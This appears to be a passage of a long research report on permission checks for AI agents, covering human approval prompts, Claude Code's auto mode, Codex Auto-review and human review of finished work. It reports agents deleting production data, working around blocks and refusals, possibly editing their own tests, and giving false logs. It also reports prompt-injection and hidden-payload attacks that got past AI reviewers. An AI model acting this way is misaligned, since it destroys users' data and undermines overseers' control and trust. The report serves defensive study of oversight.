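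Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show each planted prompt. If the timing was not random, the testers who got through 50 prompts before the planted one may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether the testers failed to recognize the danger or had stopped refusing commands in general. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

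The most important limit is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who has spent a month on a program has more reason to read a command that might erase it. In other ways, the test may have been easier than real life. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the request that destroyed PocketOS's data came from an agent trying to fix a credential problem. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The experiment cannot show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

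Another weakness of the comparison with the AI reviewer is that the testers had nothing to lose. People tend to be more careful when they have something at stake, while a model's block rate presumably doesn't depend on that. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result in its announcement that the AI reviewer would become the default. Still, the gap is very large. Even if developers caught such commands three times as often when working on their own code, they would catch only about 41% of them.

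### An agent's day under three permission designs

Yan tested people outside the software industry on everyday tasks. The 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email and calendar work in the morning, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven overstepped them, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

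Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved, but they gave permission in one of three ways. The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model had already screened the actions, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant. The third group began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

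| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Screening by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screened design, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the other participants. An analysis of only the first, randomly assigned participants gave a similar result, but it included just 16 people who wrote rules.

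The middle figure in the table reflects the participants' decisions, not an AI reviewer's accuracy. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so each one that went ahead did so because a person approved it.

Standing rules still left participants to make most decisions while the agent was working. The rules should have done well, because they let people decide calmly in advance, when it is easier to pay attention. But only "allow" and "never" rules settle a decision beforehand, and of the 140 rules the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow".

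Of the 245 overreach actions the rules group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them (67%). People who judged every action approved the same seven overreach actions only 40% of the time. The rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven, so no single action explains the difference.

Selection probably explains part of this gap. The most cautious people would have chosen "never", so those actions were refused automatically and the more permissive participants were left to answer the prompts. But selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the rules group still blocked less when automatic refusals are counted. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's study did not collect participants' reasons.

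Choosing "ask" was partly justified because the categories were broad. Three of the four covered both necessary and unwanted actions, so "never spend money" would also have blocked the ride to the airport. The exception was private information, where both actions in the simulation were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. Even there, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They could not have known when they wrote the rule that both actions would be overreach, and keeping their options open may have seemed prudent.

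Participants also approved some actions they had rejected when shown them as examples before the simulation. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to an overreach action was later asked to approve it because the rule for that category was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants reported similarly high feelings of control under all three designs, so a user's feeling of control is a poor guide to how much protection a design provides.

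Some of the overreach may have been welcome. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the people who had to approve each action said yes, which looks more like a reasonable choice than a lapse of attention. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

### Why the two results differ

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of overreach, while testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants refused only 5.9% of necessary actions, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the difference. Their d′, which measures how well people distinguish actions they should refuse from those they should approve, was about 1.8. For Anthropic's testers, it would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless commands, as Claude Code's users do. Both values are rough because they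 combine many people's answers, and the second also relies on a false alarm rate from a different group.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's study, approval of every action |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Dangerous or unwanted actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Length | More than 50 prompts for some testers | 18 prompts, about 11 minutes with the questionnaires |
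| What the prompt showed | The text of a command | A plain description of the action |
| What people knew | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | That their job was to supervise an assistant |

Research on attention suggests an explanation. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and they get worse at spotting them the longer they watch. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day, and the session ended before participants had time to tire. In Anthropic's experiment, a planted command that followed 50 harmless prompts was less than 2% of what the tester had seen.

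This explanation is an inference that neither study tested, and some of the evidence does not fit it well. Fatigue within a session cannot explain why testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands near the start. In Yan's study, screening by a model raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70% and cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, yet participants blocked slightly less of the overreach. Rarity may have an effect only when targets are much scarcer than they were in Yan's study. Wolfe and colleagues found the effect by comparing targets that appeared 50% of the time with targets that appeared 1% of the time, and none of Yan's designs came close to 1%.

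Other differences could be just as important. People can understand "Read private messages" without technical knowledge, whereas a dangerous command may look much like a safe one. Yan's participants had just answered eight questions about which actions an assistant should take without asking, so they were already thinking about permission. Anthropic's testers were interrupted by the prompts while doing a coding task.

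An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the same people, tasks and wording while varying only the number of harmless prompts between dangerous ones. Until someone runs it, Yan's 60% is a poor forecast for an agent that works all day. The bicycle shop's owner would see mostly harmless requests, many of them written as database commands, much as Anthropic's testers did. The owner would also risk losing real customers, and neither study measured how much that risk increases a person's attention.

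## Can an AI reviewer take the person's place?

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI reviewer makes most permission decisions. This is the reviewer that blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's tester experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026, and OpenAI offers a similar reviewer in Codex. But whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant, and AI reviewers make many more mistakes about that than about plainly dangerous commands.

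### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out the order in which Claude Code handles each action.

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that would let almost anything through, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that a developer can inspect those edits later in the project's version history.
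3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands and web requests. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Whatever it allows runs immediately.
4. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same material again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return.

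In Claude Code, these steps would have covered only part of the PocketOS accident. Reading a project file does not trigger a review, so the agent could have found the token unchecked. The reviewer's first chance to step in would have been the deletion request to Railway. Auto mode's default rules block the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name, but only if a model correctly identifies the request as such a deletion.

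The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer because an agent could talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also hides tool results, which may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

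When Anthropic tested letting the reviewer also read the explanations and results, the reviewer caught less overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Even with the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4821, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked that number up or guessed it.

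Users can make the reviewer stricter or more lenient by what they write. If a user writes "Don't push," the reviewer blocks code uploads that the default rules would permit. Permission has to be more specific. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch, or line of work, that it will overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. Compaction can still erase a limit stated in conversation, as it reportedly did with Summer Yue's. Anthropic therefore tells users who want "a hard guarantee" to write a rule that forbids the action.

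### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can overturn a block but cannot catch anything the filter missed. In these tests, it cleared about 810 of the 850 harmless calls the filter had stopped. It also cleared five or six of the 52 cases of overreach.

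Anthropic accepted those extra misses to avoid interrupting people. With the filter alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 calls on average, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With both stages, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 calls.

The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the filter, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

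In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix it tried outweighed the benefits. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully.

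### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

In Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it, for example to contact a blocked website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

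The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer usually receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up. It could find out who owns job 4821, but it is also exposed to any instruction planted in the tool results. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Its miss rate for overreach, about 10%, is lower than Anthropic's 17%. But the two companies used different cases, and synthetic overreach may be easier to spot than real overreach.

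### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic reported three further tests in August 2026. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

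Part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had studied, but Apollo also kept a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of the set at first, it would now miss about 8%, so most of the gain seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) still lists two basic questions for anyone building such a reviewer: what it means for a user to authorize an action, and how much the reviewer should be shown.

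In the second test, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each ten times per model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is very weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Repeats of one scenario may also tend to end the same way. If so, 72 is the better sample size, and no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

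The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

The third test used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic checked.

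Users were not randomly assigned to a mode. They may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for production systems, and those sessions would then contain more serious harm however well users answered the prompts. The flagging may also have picked up more trivial problems in auto mode, which would lower the share of serious ones even if the amount of harm were the same. The result offers some reassurance that auto mode didn't make things worse in practice, but it can't establish that the reviewer caused the difference.

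### When the request is vague

Outside researchers got much worse results when they tested requests with unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-maintenance tasks that have a clear goal but leave the permitted targets or the risk unclear. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

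Some of these never reached the reviewer, because review skips edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, the agent often edited the project's records to get the same result. Zhong and colleagues also found this kind of workaround. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the overreach and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate work.

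Ji and colleagues do not think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The figure describes how the reviewer handles unclear limits, not how often an ordinary user will run into trouble.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to find out why reviewers fail. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent with its own reviewer. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

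This was typical of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 of which broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Actions beyond the limits | Miss rate, without and with the sentence | False alarm rate, without and with the sentence |
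|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. The change within each product is much more reliable, and both kinds of error fell together, whereas Anthropic's two stages had reduced one kind only by increasing the other. The sentence also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none attempted an action outside the limits.

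The researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so the improvement is about the best that clear instructions could achieve. A real user may forget a condition or get one wrong. People can also disagree about whether a reviewer is at fault for approving something nobody had forbidden, but the colleague's files are gone either way.

A few errors remained even when the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer gave 30 actions a medium rating for risk and a low rating for authorization, meaning that the user had probably not permitted them. It still approved 16 of them, and in 15 of those cases it cited the action being small, limited or reversible.

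### Commands that hide what they do

A request can also be clear while the command does more than the user knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. In one example, a user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also replaces the source code with a comment. In the other, a database update also drops three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had asked for, so checking them against the request could not reveal the problem.

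The proposed remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes and did not slow the reviewer. A trial run suits changes to files and databases, but it would help less with an email, whose harm occurs outside the computer.

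Auto mode relies on the user's words, so it is also vulnerable when those words come from someone else. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction appeared in the user's message. The February prompt that got Claude to send out login credentials exploited the same weakness. Anthropic has since told the reviewer never to approve sending secrets or code to outsiders, whoever asks.

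Attackers can hide harm in a command too. The day after Anthropic announced its results, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but he asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version could stop an innocent-looking instruction to install a malicious package. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), published later that month, describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time. In the attack, Claude Code unpacks an archive and runs a program that loads a standard component, which then loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few cases the agent noticed the harmful code and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

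### Whether the agent and its reviewer fail together

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. This risk seems greatest when both checks are language models, particularly from the same company. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because a planted instruction that fools the agent may also fool the model guarding it. They also argue that a judge, however capable, cannot supply facts about the user's wishes that are missing from the request.

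Anthropic's design partly answers the first argument. The reviewer does not read the web page or file that misled the agent, so the same text cannot directly mislead both. The second argument has more support. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, nine models in ten configurations judged the same actions under the original requests, with miss rates from 29% to 87%. Using a reviewer from another company might reduce the misses, but no model made up for the missing rule.

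More capable reviewers were not reliably better either. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intention. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's recorded requests to a stronger model, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to carry out the second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

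People can also miss what an AI reviewer misses. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the reviewer missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They caught 137 of the 937 that the reviewer blocked. If both had checked every command, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% with the reviewer alone to 89.6%. An owner who knows which files matter might catch different commands, though.

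None of these studies isolates the effect of using similar models. Doing so would require having reviewers of equal ability from different model families judge the same agent. The evidence so far suggests that missing information is the larger problem.

### Why a low miss rate is not a limit

Unlike a rule in code, an AI reviewer can give different answers about the same action. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer on the same 24 actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that keeps trying may eventually get an action approved. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block, but the stop after three blocks in a row doesn't remove this risk.

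OpenAI reports that its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

Wang and colleagues went further and argued that human participation is indispensable. One of their reasons was that none of the 21 products they surveyed, as of April 2026, relied on a model to check actions against the user's intention. That is no longer the case, since two of those products, Claude Code and Codex, had such reviewers by the end of that month.

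### Where AI reviewers belong

No published hierarchy has an obvious place for an AI reviewer, so its rank has to be argued from the evidence. It belongs below enforced limits because it can allow the action it is meant to stop. If the bicycle shop's agent cannot delete customer records, the owner does not have to rely on a model to understand "old test data" correctly.

For a long stream of routine requests, an AI reviewer should rank above permission prompts. Unlike the testers, it did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Even its 17% miss rate on real overreach is far below the 40% rate for Yan's participants, although the two studies used different actions.

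The order can reverse when the answer depends on something only the user knows. The shop owner may know that one oddly named table belongs to the accountant, and no reviewer can work that out from "clear out old test data". A permission prompt does better here if it names the table and the shop owner reads the prompt.

Better still, the owner can supply that fact at the start. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence about what the agent may touch helps more than a stronger reviewer, and writing it takes only set-up attention. But auto mode currently encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, so a user who leaves out a limit may never be asked about it.

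The reviewer's rank also depends on the other safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company keeps its own agents inside a sandbox, restricts which sites they can reach, and uses Auto-review to handle exceptions. If Auto-review wrongly approves a request, that one action gets past the boundary and the others stay contained. Without a sandbox, the reviewer may be the only safeguard between a command and everything the user's account can reach. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

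## When is human review worth relying on?

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, even though its testers approved many dangerous commands when prompted for permission. The advice can still make sense because a permission prompt is only one kind of human review. A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts, interrupt the agent while it works, or check the finished result. Each kind shows the person different information and requires a different number of decisions.

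### What a person can add

The best argument for human review is that users know things about what they want that nobody has written down. In most cases of overreach in Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent broke an unwritten rule of this kind.

Users also change their minds about what they want while an agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Participants often revised their idea of a correct answer during the task. The researchers therefore expect human review to stay important even as models improve, because a model can't look up preferences that its user hasn't formed yet.

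People can also recognize a problem that no rule anticipated. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed those changes, so no enforced limit blocked them, but the developer could see at once that the result was wrong.

Finally, a person can be held accountable for a decision, while a model has no job or reputation to lose if it approves bad code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One of them reads and approves every line an agent writes for serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works.

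### Approving a plan

Claude Code can present a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command.

However, users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. If the bicycle shop's owner asks for a stock report and the agent proposes to group the parts by price, she may reject the plan because she wants them grouped by supplier. A plan contains many such choices, so it gives her more to disagree with than a request to run one command. Anthropic does not say why users rejected plans or how many harmful plans they approved, so the 39% cannot be compared with the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands.

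The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated planning as a negotiation. They asked the agent to justify its design, corrected its approach and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. They also split large jobs into small parts that they could test separately. This can keep a misunderstanding from spreading through the project.

But some then used the plan as a record of what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." An agent can depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. A plan for that agent's routine job would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

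Software could ask for new approval whenever the agent departs from the plan, but it would have to distinguish harmful departures from ordinary adjustments, which Shavit's strict plan check often failed to do. Plan approval therefore works better for checking whether the agent has understood the job than for controlling what it improvises later.

### Interrupting the agent

As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve more automatically but also interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so about twice as often. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% to 9% of work steps.

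Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and step in when the agent goes off track. That may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures cannot show whether it prevents harm. Users may interrupt to add a forgotten detail, and those who keep using the product for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

Interrupting an agent also requires watching it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work and relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Their tasks were mostly small, so watching mattered less, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, when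 agents could do less on their own.

Even an attentive user may be too slow to intervene. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took a single request and nine seconds. Anthropic adds that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands, and that this kind of supervision is less likely to work when one person runs several agents.

Stopping an agent does not always settle what it may do next. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusal. The researchers suggest that users need two ways to refuse, one that forbids a particular action and one that rules out the whole approach. For example, "do not read the password file" lets the agent look for the password elsewhere, while "do nothing that needs the password" rules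 that out too.

### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on reviewing finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills were given six small programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment identified the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

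Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check.

Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an assumption that lets silent defects through. One interviewee argued that developers could ignore the code altogether if a person guaranteed the tests. That person would still have to do the work of checking the tests, and somebody would have to think of the unusual cases. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may modify their own tests, so the tests also have to be protected from the agent.

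A summary of the agent's work can mislead in the same way. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked the agent to add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online shopping cart. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Across three set tasks, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, although participants could change the plan and take over the browser.

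The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than they were with the old display. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a review tool by how fast people find errors with it or how much they like it.

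Outside the laboratory, much agent-written code has no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had comments only from AI, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no outside review or comment. These figures may miss checks developers made on their own computers before submitting the code.

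Those totals are less alarming when compared with human-written code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues' counts imply that people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. The comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human work. People may read the code carefully before giving those instructions, but telling an agent to fix a failed test doesn't show that anyone examined the rest.

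People may need longer to review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Extra rounds could reflect greater care, more mistakes or both. One cause, described by Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees, is that they felt they had to reread everything after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts too.

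An AI reviewer can catch some bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested such reviewers on known bugs from GitHub. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code. It identified 79.6% of those discovered before merging, so it missed about a fifth of the bugs that human review caught. The two kinds of review complemented each other on these bugs, but the test could not include bugs that nobody has found.

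### Five conditions for useful review

The combined evidence supports relying on human review when the reviewer has few decisions to make, can see their consequences, knows the subject, has enough time, and can undo a mistake. Nobody has tested all these conditions together, and some have better support than others.

One reason to ask reviewers for few decisions is that Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on. Volume is also a problem when people review finished work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. However, making a short list slightly shorter may not help much, since Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18.

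Visible consequences matter because reviewers tend to investigate when something looks wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure also made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A prompt can help by showing an action's effect, such as "this will delete 4,000 customer records", instead of only the command.

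Reviewers need expertise in the work they are reviewing. In the same experiment, even advanced programmers resolved only 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Experts can also move into work outside their field without slowing down. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works" after releasing a feature in that programming language, which the developer had not known a month earlier.

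McDermid's condition of sufficient time also has some experimental support. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The gap exaggerates the benefit of looking longer, because part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. Deadlines can leave no time for review. A developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything."

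Reviewers have more time to catch a mistake if it can be undone, as does whoever reads the bicycle shop's log the next day. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on backups and version history for this reason. No experiment described here measured whether an undo option improves review, and having one might make some people less careful. The support for this condition therefore comes from reasoning and from accidents such as the one at PocketOS.

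The bicycle shop's owner could meet all five conditions if she had a tested backup and approved one clean-up a month from a list of each table's name, purpose and number of records. She would meet few of them if she answered database prompts while serving customers.

### Which remedies have people tested?

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for the loss of attention and skill among people who oversee agents, but they tested none of them. The table compares their six groups of remedies with the available evidence.

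| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own judgement before seeing the AI's; a prompt asks what would change their mind | Tested with AI advice, but not with agents that act |
| Decision design | Show related actions as one batch; run automatic checks first; improve the display | Mixed: fewer prompts did not help Yan's participants, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display saved time without improving accuracy |
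| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors; track review times and refusal rates | Planted errors measure performance well, but whether they improve it is uncertain |
| Training and exercises | Practise the task without AI; learn to notice fading attention | Untested for agents; safety training at work has a mixed record |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Rest restored accuracy in Mackworth's experiments, but nobody there was supervising an agent |
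| Role design | Choose qualified reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Mainly argument |

In an experiment published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. This friction reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing its explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its review tools by user satisfaction could therefore discard the most effective ones.

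Planting errors has the clearest practical use, because it shows how often reviewers miss errors, which ordinary approval records don't. Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

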